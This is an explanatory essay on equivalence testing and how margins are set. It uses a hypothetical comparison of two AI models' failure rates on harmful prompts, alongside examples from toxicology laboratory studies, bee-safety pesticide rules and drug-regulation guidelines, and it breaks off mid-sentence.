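# Setting equivalence margins before or after the data, in toxicology and in AI safety evaluation

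## What does it take to show that two things are alike?

Equivalence testing is the branch of statistics used to show that two things are alike. A company that sells a generic copy of a pill has to show that patients absorb the copy much as they absorb the original. Two toxicology laboratories that run the same assay want to know whether a customer could use either. A developer of AI systems releases a new model and says that it is about as safe as the last one. None of them can show that the two things are exactly alike. *Through the looking glass*, a guide to the statistics of clinical trials, explains that this would take an infinite sample. They can show that any difference is too small to matter, but someone has to decide how large a difference is acceptable. Statisticians call this number the equivalence margin, or just the margin. Toxicologists more often call it a threshold or a tolerability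 limit.

### Why finding no difference is not enough

In a hypothetical example, a developer wants to know whether a new model is as safe as its current one, the reference model. The developer gives each model 1,000 harmful prompts (requests that a model should refuse). The reference model gives harmful help on 30 prompts, a failure rate of 3.0%. The new model does so on 35, or 3.5%, a difference of half a percentage point.

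Most researchers would first run a difference test. They assume that the two true failure rates are equal and calculate how often chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the one they saw. That probability is the p-value, and by convention a result is statistically significant when it falls below 0.05. Here it is about 0.53, so the difference is nowhere near significant. It is very tempting to write "no significant difference in safety" and let readers take that to mean "no difference".

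A weak test can also find no significant difference when two models do differ. The power of a test is the probability that it reaches its positive conclusion when that conclusion is true. Suppose the new model's true failure rate were 4.0% and the old model's were 3.0%. With 1,000 prompts per model, a difference test would detect this less than one time in four. The rest of the time, the developer would truthfully report no significant difference, even though the new model fails a third more often. The easiest way to make that report more likely would be to test fewer prompts.

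Medical researchers have mistaken a nonsignificant difference for evidence that two treatments are alike. *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence* (Altman and Bland, 1995) describes a trial of two treatments for bleeding from swollen veins. The trialists calculated that they needed 1,800 patients, but they enrolled 100. With so few, they had a 5% chance of a significant result if the difference they thought worth finding existed. A difference test also comes out significant 5% of the time when there is no difference, so the trial's result was almost no evidence either way. The trialists still concluded that the treatments were equally effective, although their 95% confidence interval, the range of true differences that the data left plausible, included differences in cure rate of up to 20 percentage points.

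In *Nonsignificance misinterpreted as an effect's absence in psychology*, Murphy, Merz and colleagues (2025) read the discussion sections of 599 articles from ten journals. They estimate that 76% to 85% of psychology articles that discuss a non-significant finding treat it as showing no effect. This estimate counts soft wording such as "similar" as a claim of no effect. For articles that plainly claimed no effect in the population at large, the estimate is still 54% to 62%. None of the articles stated the smallest effect that its authors would have cared about. The same mistake was common in medicine in the 1990s. *Evaluating rural health outcomes* cites a survey by Greene and colleagues of 88 medical reports that investigated or claimed equivalence. In 59 of them, the claim rested on a non-significant difference test. Only 23% used a suitable test with a margin that the researchers had set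 beforehand.

### Turning the burden of proof round

Any test of this kind places the burden of proof on one of two hypotheses. According to Walker and Nowacki's *Understanding Equivalence and Noninferiority Testing* (2010), researchers establish the research hypothesis only if the evidence for it is strong, and otherwise keep its opposite, the null hypothesis. In a difference test, the research hypothesis is that a difference exists, so a weak study leaves "no difference" as the default. That default does little harm when someone is trying to prove that a new drug works, but it favors someone who is trying to prove that two things are alike.

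An equivalence test swaps the two hypotheses. Write θ for the true difference, here the new model's failure rate minus the reference model's, and Δ for the margin. Then:

Null hypothesis: θ ≤ −Δ or θ ≥ Δ (the difference is at least as large as the margin)

Research hypothesis: −Δ < θ < Δ (the difference is smaller than the margin)

The developer now assumes that the models differ by an amount that matters, and needs enough evidence to reject that assumption. With too few prompts or too much noise, the developer can't reject it. A type I error is concluding that the research hypothesis is true when it is false, which here means declaring two models equivalent when they differ by at least the margin. Power is now the probability of showing equivalence when the models really are equivalent.

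If an equivalence test fails, the developer has not shown that the two things are alike, but has not proved that they differ either. A larger study might still show equivalence. Likewise, failing to find a difference does not prove that two things are alike.

A study that is poor at detecting differences makes things look alike, and the swap makes this weakness worse. If the 1,000 prompts were so clumsy that any model would refuse them all, both models would score zero failures and pass at almost any margin. Drug regulators call a study's ability to detect a difference, if one exists, assay sensitivity. Running an equivalence test does not give a study that ability.

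### Two one-sided tests

The standard procedure comes from the regulation of generic drugs. Donald Schuirmann, a statistician at the US Food and Drug Administration, compared it with the power approach, then in common use, in *A Comparison of the Two One-Sided Tests Procedure and the Power Approach* (1987). Under the power approach, researchers first ran a difference test. If the difference was not significant, they estimated whether their study would have had at least 80% power to detect a difference as large as the margin. If so, they declared equivalence.

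Schuirmann's example shows that the power approach can fail to find equivalence because a study is more precise. People still use the same reasoning when they say that a null result must mean something because the sample was large. Take a margin of 20 units and a small study of about a dozen subjects. If the observed difference is 10 units and its standard error (the typical size of the chance error in it) is 6, the power approach gives equivalence. If a far more precise study finds the same difference with a standard error of 2, the difference is statistically significant, and the power approach no longer gives equivalence. The method also doesn't hold its error rate at the level its users supposed. In Schuirmann's calculations, the risk of wrongly declaring equivalence peaks at about 6% in a study of that small size and at nearly 10% in a larger one, and it approaches 20% as studies grow.

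The two one-sided tests procedure, or TOST, splits the null hypothesis into its two halves and tests each. Write *d* for the observed difference and SE for its standard error. The developer computes

(*d* + Δ) / SE, to test whether the true difference could be as low as −Δ, and

(Δ − *d*) / SE, to test whether it could be as high as +Δ.

If both numbers exceed a critical value (1.645 for large samples at the 5% level), the developer rejects both possibilities and concludes that the true difference lies between the equivalence margins. If either number falls short, equivalence remains unproven.

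A simpler way to do the same thing is to draw the 90% confidence interval for the difference and check whether all of it lies between −Δ and +Δ. The two methods always agree. A 90% interval matches a 5% test because it leaves out 5% at each end, and each one-sided test concerns one end. The risk of wrongly declaring equivalence is at most 5%, even with two tests. The true difference cannot be both below −Δ and above +Δ, so at most one half of the null hypothesis is true, and a wrong verdict of equivalence requires wrongly rejecting that half. *What to make of equivalence testing with a post-specified margin?* (Campbell and Gustafson, 2020) states this guarantee formally and adds the condition that the margin must be independent of the data.

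### The verdict on the two models

Treating the two sets of answers as separate samples gives a standard error of about 0.79 percentage points for the invented models, so the 90% interval runs from about −0.8 to +1.8 points.

The interval fits within a margin of 2 points. The two test values are 3.15 and 1.89, both above 1.645, so the developer may say that the models are equivalent to within 2 points. With a margin of 1 point, the interval extends past the upper limit. The test values are then 1.89 and 0.63, and because the second is below 1.645, the developer may not claim equivalence to within 1 point.

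The models could not have passed the 1-point test. At failure rates near 3%, 1,000 prompts per model give an interval about 2.6 points wide, but the range from −1 to +1 is only 2 points wide, so even two models with identical scores would have failed. At the 2-point margin, the power is about 62% for two models with equal true rates, which is usable but low. Anyone who sets the margin first can calculate this before running any prompts. A later section gives the formulas.

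In a very large test, a difference can be statistically significant and still small enough for the models to pass as equivalent. With 100,000 prompts per model and the same two failure rates, the 90% interval would shrink to roughly +0.4 to +0.6 points. The difference would be highly significant, and the models would pass as equivalent even with a margin of 1 point. The new model would be slightly worse, but by an amount that someone had already agreed to ignore. Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026), in *Beyond "Non-Significant" Results*, recommend considering both kinds of test together so that a researcher can tell a real but negligible effect from a question that the data leave open.

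The two kinds of test disagree fairly often in practice. Walker and Nowacki describe a comparison of vaccination rates between white children and three minority groups in the United States, for seven vaccines, with a margin of 5 percentage points. The difference test and TOST led to contradictory conclusions in 9 of the 21 comparisons. For the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine, coverage among Black children was both significantly different from coverage among white children and equivalent to it. For Asian children, the difference was not significant, but TOST did not show equivalence either.

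### One direction or both

The margin so far applies in both directions, so a new model that was much safer than the reference model would fail the test. Suppose the new model gave harmful help on 5 prompts and the reference model did so on 30. The difference would be −2.5 points, the interval would extend well below −2, and the developer could not claim equivalence, even though nobody would object to the change.

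A non-inferiority test shows only that the new item is not worse than the reference by more than the margin. For failure rates, where lower is better, the upper end of the interval must lie below +Δ. The European Medicines Agency's draft *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025) uses the term non-inferior safety when a trial aims to show that a treatment does not raise the risk of an adverse reaction by an unacceptable amount. When a developer says that a new model is as safe as the last one, non-inferiority is usually the claim that matters. Two laboratories that want to use each other's results need a two-sided equivalence test, because consistently low readings are as much of a problem as consistently high ones.

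For the invented models the choice makes no difference. The upper end of the interval, +1.8, is what decides the matter either way.

The confidence level can determine whether a claim of equivalence passes. European drug regulators have long asked for more certainty than TOST at the 5% level provides. *Points to Consider on Switching Between Superiority and Non-Inferiority* (2000), from the EMEA (now the EMA), set 95% intervals as the rule for clinical trials and kept 90% for bioequivalence studies, which compare how the body absorbs two formulations. The 2025 draft keeps the 95% interval, which cuts the type I error to 2.5%. For the two models, the 95% interval runs from −1.05 to +2.05, so the claim that passed with a margin of 2 points now narrowly fails.

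| What the developer tests | Interval, in percentage points | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Any difference, 5% level | 95%: −1.05 to +2.05 | Not significant |
| Equivalence within 2 points, 5% level | 90%: −0.8 to +1.8 | Shown |
| Equivalence within 1 point, 5% level | 90%: −0.8 to +1.8 | Not shown |
| Equivalence within 2 points, 2.5% level | 95%: −1.05 to +2.05 | Not shown |

### The number that the data do not contain

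All four rows come from the same 2,000 answers, but the verdict can change from "equivalent" to "not shown to be equivalent" depending on whether the margin is 1 point or 2, or on which of two confidence levels is used. The results can't determine either choice. There are conventions for the confidence level, but the margin usually has to come from a judgement about harm. With a reference rate of 3.0%, a margin of 2 points tolerates a new model that fails almost 5% of the time, two-thirds more often than the old one. Schuirmann thought it obvious that the limits should be set by experts in medicine and pharmacology, "not by the statistician!"

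In AI research, it is often unclear whether anyone has chosen a margin. In *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, Singh (2026) audited published claims that a compressed model, one shrunk to use fewer computing resources, performs as well as its original. None of the 16 eligible claims had a numerical margin stated in advance. Singh objects that this leaves readers with no standard to check the claims against, but does not call any of them false.

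Other researchers do give a number. For *NOLLI*, a set of logic puzzles in English and Korean, Choi, Park and colleagues (2026) set a margin of 10 percentage points beforehand. They found that the models' accuracy on directly translated puzzles was equivalent in the two languages, with observed gaps from −2.7 to +5.0 points. A reader may still wonder why they chose 10 points. *PRISM* (2026), a study of interventions on the internal activity of language models that use software tools, uses a margin of 7 points for the gap between two variants of its method. A reviewer suggested this margin after the main results were in. All five comparisons passed, but the paper acknowledges that nobody had independently established 7 points as negligible.

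The EMEA warned in 2000 that once the results are known, one can always find a margin that they satisfy. For the two models, any margin above 1.8 points would do. A developer who proposes 2 points after seeing that interval may be right that it is a suitable margin, but an outsider can't tell whether the developer chose it on its merits or because the results satisfy it. The statistics are nearly forty years old and not much disputed, but they leave open the hard questions of who sets the margin, when, and on what grounds.

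## Why do toxicologists often have no threshold in advance, and what can they then claim?

When toxicologists validate a new assay, several laboratories test the same chemicals with it to see whether their results are similar. Calling the results equivalent requires a margin, and often nobody has set one. In *Similarity of multiple dose-response curves in interlaboratory studies in regulatory toxicology*, Hothorn and Spiliotopoulos (2022) identify the main problem as the lack of predefined equivalence limits for the particular assay and endpoint. They therefore cannot run the standard equivalence test, but they still want to say whether the laboratories agree.

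They do not explain at length why the limits are missing. Part of the reason is probably the way toxicology guidelines define a positive result. In the micronucleus assay, a test for chromosome damage, the guideline's criterion is a statistically significant rise in response with dose, and Hothorn and Spiliotopoulos adopt the same criterion. Toxicologists can apply it without deciding how large a rise matters, and without that decision it is hard to say how far apart two laboratories' rises may be. Setting a limit is also hard because analysts often transform the raw counts before comparing them, and few people have a view on how large a difference in transformed units is too large.

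### Seven laboratories and one compound

The example uses a version of the Ames test, the standard bacterial test for whether a chemical causes mutations. The bacteria carry a defect that stops them from making an amino acid they need, and a new mutation can repair that defect. Researchers expose the bacteria to increasing doses and count the revertants, the bacteria that can grow again. The microplate version, Ames MPF, does this in small wells of liquid instead of on agar plates.

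In the validation study, seven laboratories tested six compounds on five bacterial strains, with and without an extract that imitates the body's metabolism. Hothorn and Spiliotopoulos analyze compound 4 at a zero dose (the control) and six concentrations. Each combination of laboratory and concentration, or cell, pools six values, three with the extract and three without. If the compound acts differently with the extract, pooling increases the scatter within each cell.

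The plotted curves all rise and have similar shapes, but their heights differ. For instance, comparable counts are all lower in laboratory 3 than in laboratory 7. The spread tends to grow with concentration, so the authors recommend a variance estimate that allows for unequal spread.

### Comparing rises instead of heights

The usual first step is an F-test for interaction, which checks whether the effect of dose depends on the laboratory. It gives one p-value for the whole experiment, so a low value doesn't show which laboratory differs from the others, or whether the result comes from a small difference between two high doses that no toxicologist would care about. Hothorn and Spiliotopoulos therefore replace the F-test with contrasts, which are weighted differences between averages.

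For the doses they use the contrasts of the Williams trend test. With a control C and three doses, D1 to D3, there are three:

D3 − C

(D2 + D3)/2 − C

(D1 + D2 + D3)/3 − C

If the response keeps rising up to the top dose, the difference between the top dose and the control stands out most. If it levels off early, comparing the control with an average over several doses detects the rise better, because the average uses more data. The test takes the largest of the three contrasts (six if there are six doses), relative to its standard error, and corrects for that selection.

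For the laboratories, they compare each one with the average of the others. This takes seven comparisons, while comparing every pair would take 21.

They then multiply the two sets together. For laboratory 7 and the top dose, the result is

(lab 7 at top dose − lab 7 at control) − (other labs at top dose − other labs at control)

Suppose that laboratory 7 climbs from 4 to 10 units and the others climb from 2 to 7 on average. The rises are 6 and 5, so this interaction contrast is 1. Six dose contrasts times seven laboratories make 42 of them. (The text of the paper speaks of 36, but its tables list 42.)

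A laboratory that reads two units high at every dose looks perfectly similar to the others, because a constant shift cancels out and leaves interaction contrasts of zero. That is fine if the assay's users look only for a trend, but a customer who moved from laboratory 3 to laboratory 7 and compared raw counts would notice the difference. Also, each laboratory is compared with the average of the others, so two of seven laboratories can both be within the margin and still differ from each other by up to 1.7 times the margin.

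### Two substitutes for a margin

Without a margin, toxicologists can calculate confidence intervals for all the contrasts and judge afterwards whether the differences look tolerable. Hothorn and Spiliotopoulos plot the 42 intervals, and laboratory 7 visibly differs from the others. They draw no limit on the plot, but readers can apply their own. The intervals also get narrower as the data improve, so better data can give stronger evidence of similarity, as they should.

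Their other option is to run difference tests and treat p > 0.10 as similarity. They describe this as borrowing toxicology's proof-of-hazard standard. In a proof of hazard, researchers assume that a chemical is harmless and need evidence that it does harm, whereas in a proof of safety they assume harm and need evidence to rule it out. Irwin Bross argued in *Biometrics* in 1985 that safety is much harder to prove than hazard.

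Researchers on genetically modified crops adopted the same vocabulary, for example in *The use of statistical tools in field testing*, a review of field trials. *A statistical assessment of differences and equivalences*, which compares modified plants with conventional ones, objects to the phrase "proof of hazard" because many differences between two plants pose no hazard. That objection is fair, but it concerns what a significant difference means. The p > 0.10 rule has a problem with non-significant results, because it treats a failure to prove a difference as proof of similarity, the mistake that Altman and Bland warned against.

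The rule does contain a margin, but a hidden one that moves with the quality of the study. A single comparison gives p > 0.10 whenever the observed difference is less than about 1.645 standard errors. So the largest difference that can pass is 1.645 × SE, and the standard error grows with noise and shrinks with replication. Take the contrast for one laboratory against six others, top dose against control, and suppose that values in every cell have the same standard deviation, σ. With *n* values per cell,

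SE = σ × √(2 × 7/6 ÷ *n*) ≈ 1.53σ/√*n*

The table shows what this does to the verdict, next to a TOST whose margin someone has fixed at one standard deviation.

| Values per cell | Largest observed difference that passes p > 0.10 | Chance of passing p > 0.10 when the true difference is 1σ | Chance of passing TOST (margin 1σ) when there is no true difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.5σ | 69% | 0% |
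| 6 | 1.0σ | 52% | 0% |
| 24 | 0.5σ | 6% | 88% |

With six values per cell, as for compound 4, a laboratory that truly differs by one standard deviation passes the p > 0.10 rule about half the time. With three values, it passes 69% of the time. If the laboratories are alike, they pass 90% of the time whatever the sample size, so the organizers of a validation study gain nothing from extra replicates and risk exposing a difference.

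By contrast, on these assumptions, TOST with a fixed margin of one standard deviation could never have shown similarity on this contrast in a study the size of the compound 4 example. The interval would have been too wide to fit within the margin, as with the two AI models and the 1-point margin.

Some toxicologists don't accept the substitute. In *Lack of adverse effects in subchronic and chronic toxicity/carcinogenicity studies*, researchers who fed rats a genetically modified maize, NK603, explain why they tested for equivalence directly, using limits based on historical control animals. In the traditional approach, toxicologists look for a significant difference first and only then judge whether it matters. The researchers object that this approach misses relevant differences at an unknown rate.

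### Which laboratories are alike, and are all of them?

A claim of similarity between several laboratories can be partial or global. Global similarity means that all of them are alike within the margin. Partial similarity means that some named laboratories are alike within the margin, while others are not shown to be. Statisticians support the two claims with different rules. (The same choice comes up when an AI developer tests a model on several categories of hazard.)

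For a global claim, researchers can use the intersection-union rule. They start by assuming that at least one laboratory differs by the margin or more, and reject this assumption only if every equivalence test passes. Each test can run at the ordinary 5% level with no correction for the number of tests, because if laboratory 7, say, truly differs by that much, researchers can wrongly accept the global claim only if laboratory 7's own test wrongly passes. TOST is a small case of this rule and needs no correction for the same reason.

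Under the union-intersection rule, the analyst assumes that every contrast is zero and rejects that assumption if any one contrast is large enough. Forty-two contrasts give 42 chances of a false alarm, so the analyst raises the p-values to correct for this. Hothorn and Spiliotopoulos use this rule across the contrasts because they want to see which laboratories stand out. The same kind of correction is also appropriate in a proper equivalence test that names the similar laboratories one by one, where it widens the confidence intervals and makes every claim of similarity harder to establish.

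Under the p > 0.10 rule, the correction has the opposite effect, because a high p-value counts as similarity and the correction can only raise p-values. Each extra comparison therefore makes it easier for all the others to pass, as happened with compound 4.

| Analysis | Number of comparisons | Lowest p-value | Verdict of Hothorn and Spiliotopoulos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall F-test | 1 | 0.10 | An interaction cannot be excluded |
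| Top dose against control only | 7 | 0.100 (lab 7) | Partial: labs 1 to 6 equivalent, lab 7 borderline |
| Full set of Williams contrasts | 42 | 0.151 (lab 7) | Global: all seven equivalent |

Both values for laboratory 7 are for the same contrast, which compares its rise from control to top dose with the rise at the other laboratories. Laboratory 7's data are the same in both rows. When the analysts added 35 other comparisons, the verdict changed from partial to global similarity. The p-value for laboratory 6 on the same contrast also rose, from 0.120 to 0.184.

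Hothorn and Spiliotopoulos add that they can also claim global equivalence by the intersection-union rule, which requires an uncorrected p > 0.10 for every contrast. By their own numbers, however, laboratory 7 fails this rule. Its corrected p-value is 0.100, and correction never lowers a p-value, so the uncorrected value cannot be above 0.100. In a balanced design the seven comparisons are nearly independent, and a corrected value of 0.100 then corresponds to an uncorrected one of about 0.015. That is far below 0.10, and an ordinary difference test at the 5% level would flag the laboratory.

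There is also a biological reason to take the deviation seriously, since laboratory 7 used bacteria from a different source, with a higher rate of spontaneous reversion. Hothorn and Spiliotopoulos mention this but argue that the top dose should not matter, because users of the Ames assay base their decisions on lower doses. That may well be right as toxicology, but it is hard to reconcile with their reason for simplifying the analysis to seven comparisons, which was that the top dose against control is the most important single contrast in the Williams test. The partial claim has a smaller flaw, because laboratories 1 to 6 passed by comparison with averages that include laboratory 7.

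Without a threshold, toxicologists can still make useful claims about a new assay. They can say that the curves rise in all seven laboratories, that laboratory 7 deviates most and why it probably does, and that the true differences plausibly lie within the plotted intervals. They cannot yet claim partial or global similarity, because both definitions require a margin.

### Tests that cannot start without a threshold

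Other statisticians compare whole dose-response curves in a way that makes it impossible to leave the threshold out. Dette, Möllenhoff and colleagues (2018), in *Equivalence of regression curves*, fit one curve to each of two groups and measure the distance between the curves. This can be the largest vertical gap anywhere in the dose range,

d = max |m₁(x) − m₂(x)|,

or the squared gap added up over the whole range. They work with full curves because summary figures can mislead. Two drugs may produce the same total exposure and the same peak concentration in the blood while their profiles over time look quite different.

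The starting assumption is that *d* is at least as large as a threshold ε, fixed beforehand. The test then runs as follows:

1. Fit both curves and calculate the distance between them.
2. If the distance is below ε, fit the curves again under the constraint that they lie exactly ε apart. This gives the best account of the data in which the curves still count as different.
3. Simulate many new data sets from the constrained curves and calculate the distance in each.
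4. Declare the curves equivalent if the observed distance is smaller than all but the lowest 5% of the simulated ones.

Step 2 needs a value for ε, so an analyst without a threshold cannot complete the procedure. Noisy data also make similarity harder to show, because the simulated distances scatter widely and the observed distance has to be very small to fall in the lowest 5%. An older method requires the entire confidence band around the difference between the curves to lie within the threshold. Dette and colleagues found that this method is too cautious and often fails to recognize equivalent curves.

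A related method gives a confidence interval for the largest gap. Bretz, Möllenhoff and colleagues (2018), in *Assessing the similarity of dose response and target doses*, apply it to a planned trial of a weight-loss drug taken either once or twice a day. The real trial was unfinished, so they simulated 350 patients. The interval allows a gap of up to 2.748 points in percentage weight loss, so they can claim similarity only with a margin above that. This extreme occurs at dose zero, where patients on either schedule would be taking a placebo, so it reflects uncertainty in the two fitted curves rather than an effect of the drug.

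*Testing for similarity of dose response in multi-regional clinical trials* (Dette, Koletzko and Bretz, 2024) extends the approach to several groups at once, which is close to the problem of the seven laboratories. It compares each region in a drug trial with the full population. Its example uses 369 patients with irritable bowel syndrome and a threshold of 0.4 on a pain score.

| Region | Patients | Largest gap from full population | p-value |
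|---|---|---|---|
| Europe | 170 | 0.087 | 0.067 |
| North America | 141 | 0.116 | 0.138 |
| Japan | 58 | 0.337 | 0.156 |
| All three together | 369 | 0.337 | 0.201 |

In these tests a low p-value is evidence for similarity. Dette and colleagues can claim similarity only for Europe at the 10% level, and for no region at the 5% level. But the data set had no record of where patients lived, so they assigned patients to regions at random, and the true curves must be the same in all three. A difference test on groups like these would give "no significant difference" nine times out of ten at the 10% level. The equivalence test mostly fails to establish similarity because 58 patients spread over five doses provide too little data.

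An explicit threshold may not be sensible. In the fitted curves, the drug's effect at the top dose is about 0.58 points in the full population. With a threshold of 0.4, a region where the drug worked only a third as well could still count as similar. Dette and colleagues use 0.4 only as an illustration and tell readers to settle the threshold with the clinical team for each application. They also plot the p-values for thresholds from 0 to 1. The p-values fall almost to zero as the threshold approaches 1, and they conclude that any curve can pass if the threshold is large enough, though the claim of similarity means less as the threshold grows.

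Clinical researchers have no general rule for picking the threshold either. In *Equivalence tests for binary efficacy-toxicity responses* (Möllenhoff, Dette and Bretz, 2019), two treatments count as equivalent only if the difference between their benefit curves and the difference between their side-effect curves each stay within their own threshold, which is the intersection-union rule again. The paper says that no general recommendations exist for choosing these thresholds, but that 10 to 20 percentage points seem reasonable based on regulatory guidelines. That would be a large difference to tolerate in the rate of a serious side effect.

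### A limit that a regulator did set

Toxicologists can have a threshold in advance when a regulator supplies one. In 2023 the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) recommended treating a pesticide as low risk to honeybees if it shrinks colonies by less than 10%. Companies have to show this with a one-sided equivalence test in the field. EFSA's *Revised guidance on the risk assessment of plant protection products on bees* justifies this burden of proof on the grounds that a product reaches field trials only after simpler tests have failed to exclude a risk, so assessors start by assuming that it does harm.

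The earlier practice was to look for a significant effect and, if there was none, often to treat the pesticide as safe. *Equivalence testing in pesticide risk assessment* (Wintermantel, Osterman and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of 63 field and semi-field studies on neonicotinoid insecticides. None had enough power to detect a 7% loss of bees, the limit in EFSA's earlier guidance. Fewer than 27% could detect a loss of more than 35%, which experts consider critical for a colony's survival.

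The new test is not especially strict, since EFSA set the significance level at 20%, meaning a pesticide exactly at the 10% limit would pass one time in five. Critics still found it too hard to pass. Hotopp and colleagues, a group of risk assessors from industry and public bodies, simulated harmless pesticides, and most failed. To allow for the natural variability of bee colonies, they proposed measuring the loss from the lower end of the control group's 90% confidence interval instead of from the group's average.

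With that change, the more the control colonies vary, the lower the starting point and the larger the loss that can pass. In simulations by Wintermantel and colleagues with six sites per treatment, which is typical of current practice, the modified test passed half of the pesticides that destroy 12% of a colony and a third of those that destroy 15%. EFSA's version passed fewer than 20% of harmful pesticides at every size of effect. To give the same protection at the recommended study size, the modified test would need a nominal significance level of about 2% instead of 20%. It would then fail harmless pesticides just as often as EFSA's version does, so the proposal loosened the limit without improving the statistics.

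The critics have a point about cost, although Hotopp and colleagues simulated only half the usual number of sites. In the simulations of Wintermantel and colleagues, nine sites per treatment are enough to clear a harmless pesticide with 80% power, but a pesticide that shrinks colonies by 5%, well within the limit, needs about 34, or 24 to 25 if researchers adjust for initial colony size. EFSA also treats a failure to show low risk as high risk. A failed equivalence test does not prove harm, but the rule is defensible as a policy for approving pesticides, because somebody has to bear the consequences of the uncertainty.

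### Tolerable uncertainty in read-across

Toxicologists face a similar gap in read-across, where they predict the toxicity of an untested chemical from the test results of a similar one, often to avoid an animal experiment. Under guidance, the uncertainty of such a prediction should be "tolerable", but EFSA's recent guidance uses the term without giving an acceptable level. Toxicologists have recently tried to derive one from past practice.

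Cronin and Schultz (2026), in *A scheme for the assessment and definition of tolerable uncertainty in read-across*, propose a way to find the level of uncertainty. They list seven sources, six of which concern chemical structure and properties, such as whether two molecules react with proteins in the same way. The seventh is the quality of the toxicity data. An assessor grades the uncertainty from each source as very low, low, moderate or high, and weights it by how much the source matters for the effect in question. For skin allergy, reactivity matters a lot and general chemical class matters fairly little. The overall grade normally cannot be better than the worst grade among the high-impact sources.

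To decide how much overall uncertainty is tolerable, Cronin and Schultz graded the read-across predictions in 25 published safety assessments of fragrance ingredients. Expert reviewers had already accepted these predictions, so Cronin and Schultz declared their uncertainty tolerable and planned to use the highest level among them as the limit. All but one were graded low or very low, and the exception was moderate, so by their own rule the limit should have been moderate. They conclude instead that low or very low uncertainty is likely to be tolerable, and explain that more data could have improved the exceptional case.

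The cautious reading is probably better, but they arrived at it by judgement after seeing the grades. The sample could not have settled the matter anyway, because a limit has to separate acceptable cases from unacceptable ones and the sample contains only predictions that reviewers accepted. Failed read-across predictions are not published, as Cronin and Schultz note. They also did not check whether the 25 predictions were correct.

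They acknowledge that fragrance ingredients have unusually plentiful data and are not very diverse chemically, which helps explain the low grades. They also declare that Cronin sits on the Expert Panel for Fragrance Safety and that Schultz used to. They say assessors should normally set the tolerable level for a specific purpose when they formulate the problem, before making the prediction.

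## Where does a defensible margin come from?

Outside AI, people who set a margin before a study usually get it in one of five ways. They ask how much harm would be acceptable, preserve a share of an effect that earlier trials established, follow a convention, measure how much accepted products already differ, or borrow a standard effect size. Drug regulators have used or debated most of these methods for decades. Each method justifies a different claim, and they can give very different margins for the same comparison.

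### The largest loss that people would accept

The most direct way to set a margin is to work out how a difference would affect people and find the largest difference they would accept. The European Medicines Agency calls this the clinical justification in its 2025 draft guideline, and asks for one whenever a company wants to show that a new drug is nearly as good as an existing one, or that the two are equivalent. In safety trials, such as those that track heart problems, the margin might be an acceptable increase in risk.

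The agency expects companies to cite earlier trials of treatments for the same disease, including trials where people concluded that a difference of a certain size did not matter. If there is little evidence, it recommends consulting experts or patients' representatives. It also says the margin should be considerably smaller than the effect of the weakest treatment that doctors still accept as effective, and normally smaller than the minimal clinically important difference, roughly the smallest change that patients notice and care about. Researchers easily confuse that difference with a margin. If patients notice a change of 10 points on a pain scale, a drug that is 9.9 points worse could pass with a margin of 10.

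Companies may want a larger margin because their drug is easier to take or has fewer side effects. The agency does not accept this argument at the planning stage. It wants the company to demonstrate the advantage in the trial, so that regulators can weigh it against any loss of efficacy afterwards.

There is no formula for setting a defensible margin. Two panels of experts could reach different margins, and the people who would bear the harm may not sit on either panel. But a defensible margin comes with a claim about harm, so a reader who disagrees can say which part of the claim is wrong.

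The EMA has probably not finished its *Draft guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials*. The consultation closed on 31 May 2026, and the guideline's web page still listed it as a draft in August. The EMA's *Draft consolidated 3-year rolling work plan for the Methodology Working Party* (2025) lists it as an ongoing activity and gives no completion date. Until the agency adopts it, the 2000 and 2005 guidelines it is meant to replace presumably still apply.

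### Keeping a share of a known effect

Sometimes a company only wants to show that its new drug works, but can't ethically give patients a placebo because a good treatment already exists. It compares the new drug with the existing one instead, and uses earlier trials to infer how the new drug would have done against a placebo. The margin has to be smaller than the existing drug's benefit over a placebo, or a drug that does nothing could pass.

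The European Medicines Agency describes a fixed-margin method for this, with an example:

1. Pool the earlier trials of the existing drug against placebo and calculate a 95% confidence interval for its benefit. In the example, the estimate is 13 units and the interval runs from 10 to 16.
2. Take the lower end, 10, as the largest possible margin, in case the true benefit is that small.
3. Decide what share of the benefit the new drug must preserve, and reduce the margin to match. For 60%, the margin is (1 − 0.6) × 10 = 4.
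4. Run the new trial and check that its 95% interval, for the new drug minus the existing one, lies wholly above −4.

In the example, the new drug does 5 units better than the existing one, with an interval from −1 to 11. The lower end is above −4, so the drug passes, and the company may claim that it preserves at least 60% of the existing drug's benefit. The claim includes "at least" because the existing drug's true benefit may be more than 10. If it is 13, a loss of 4 leaves 69%. But the trial is not very precise, and the new drug passes only because it happened to look better. If the two drugs had performed the same, the interval would have run from −6 to 6, and the new drug would have failed.

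The method relies on the existing drug working as well in the new trial as it did in the old ones, which the agency calls the constancy assumption. The assumption can fail if patients today are less ill or get better care alongside the drug. Suppose the existing drug now adds only 3 units over placebo. A new drug that does nothing would then be 3 units worse than the existing drug, which is within the margin of 4, so a large enough trial would probably pass it. One purpose of the retained share is to allow for such changes, but no share is certain to be large enough. The agency warns that a margin may stop being appropriate if the existing drug performs differently from what the company assumed.

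There is also a synthesis approach, which combines the old and new data in a single calculation. To estimate the new drug's benefit over placebo, the fixed-margin method adds the two standard errors:

SE(new trial) + SE(old trials) = 3.06 + 1.53 = 4.59

The synthesis approach combines them as independent errors, which gives a smaller number:

√(3.06² + 1.53²) = 3.42

Both methods estimate a benefit of 18 units in the example, but the interval runs from 9.0 to 27.0 with the fixed-margin method and from 11.3 to 24.7 with the synthesis approach. The synthesis approach gives a narrower interval from the same data, but a company using it states only a percentage. Unless the company also states the loss in units that patients could feel, nobody can judge whether that loss would be acceptable.

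The fixed-margin method produces a loss in real units, but it does not show that the loss is acceptable either. If a treatment saves 50 of every 100 patients, a replacement that preserves 60% of the benefit saves 30, so another 20 die. The agency likewise says that a large reduction in a drug's effect is not tolerable just because the effect is large. It says a company that sets its margin by the share of the effect retained still has to explain what the loss would mean clinically.

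### The 80% to 125% rule

Companies that make generic drugs rarely have to justify a margin, because regulators supply one. In a typical study, healthy volunteers take the generic and the original on separate occasions. Researchers measure each drug's peak concentration in the blood and total exposure over time, then calculate the ratio of the two drugs' averages for each measure. According to *Switching Design for Assessment of Interchangeability in Biosimilar Studies*, most regulators require the 90% confidence interval for each ratio to lie between 80% and 125%.

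The range looks lopsided, but it is symmetrical for ratios. If product A delivers 80% as much of the drug as product B, then B delivers 125% as much as A. On a logarithmic scale, the two limits are the same distance from zero:

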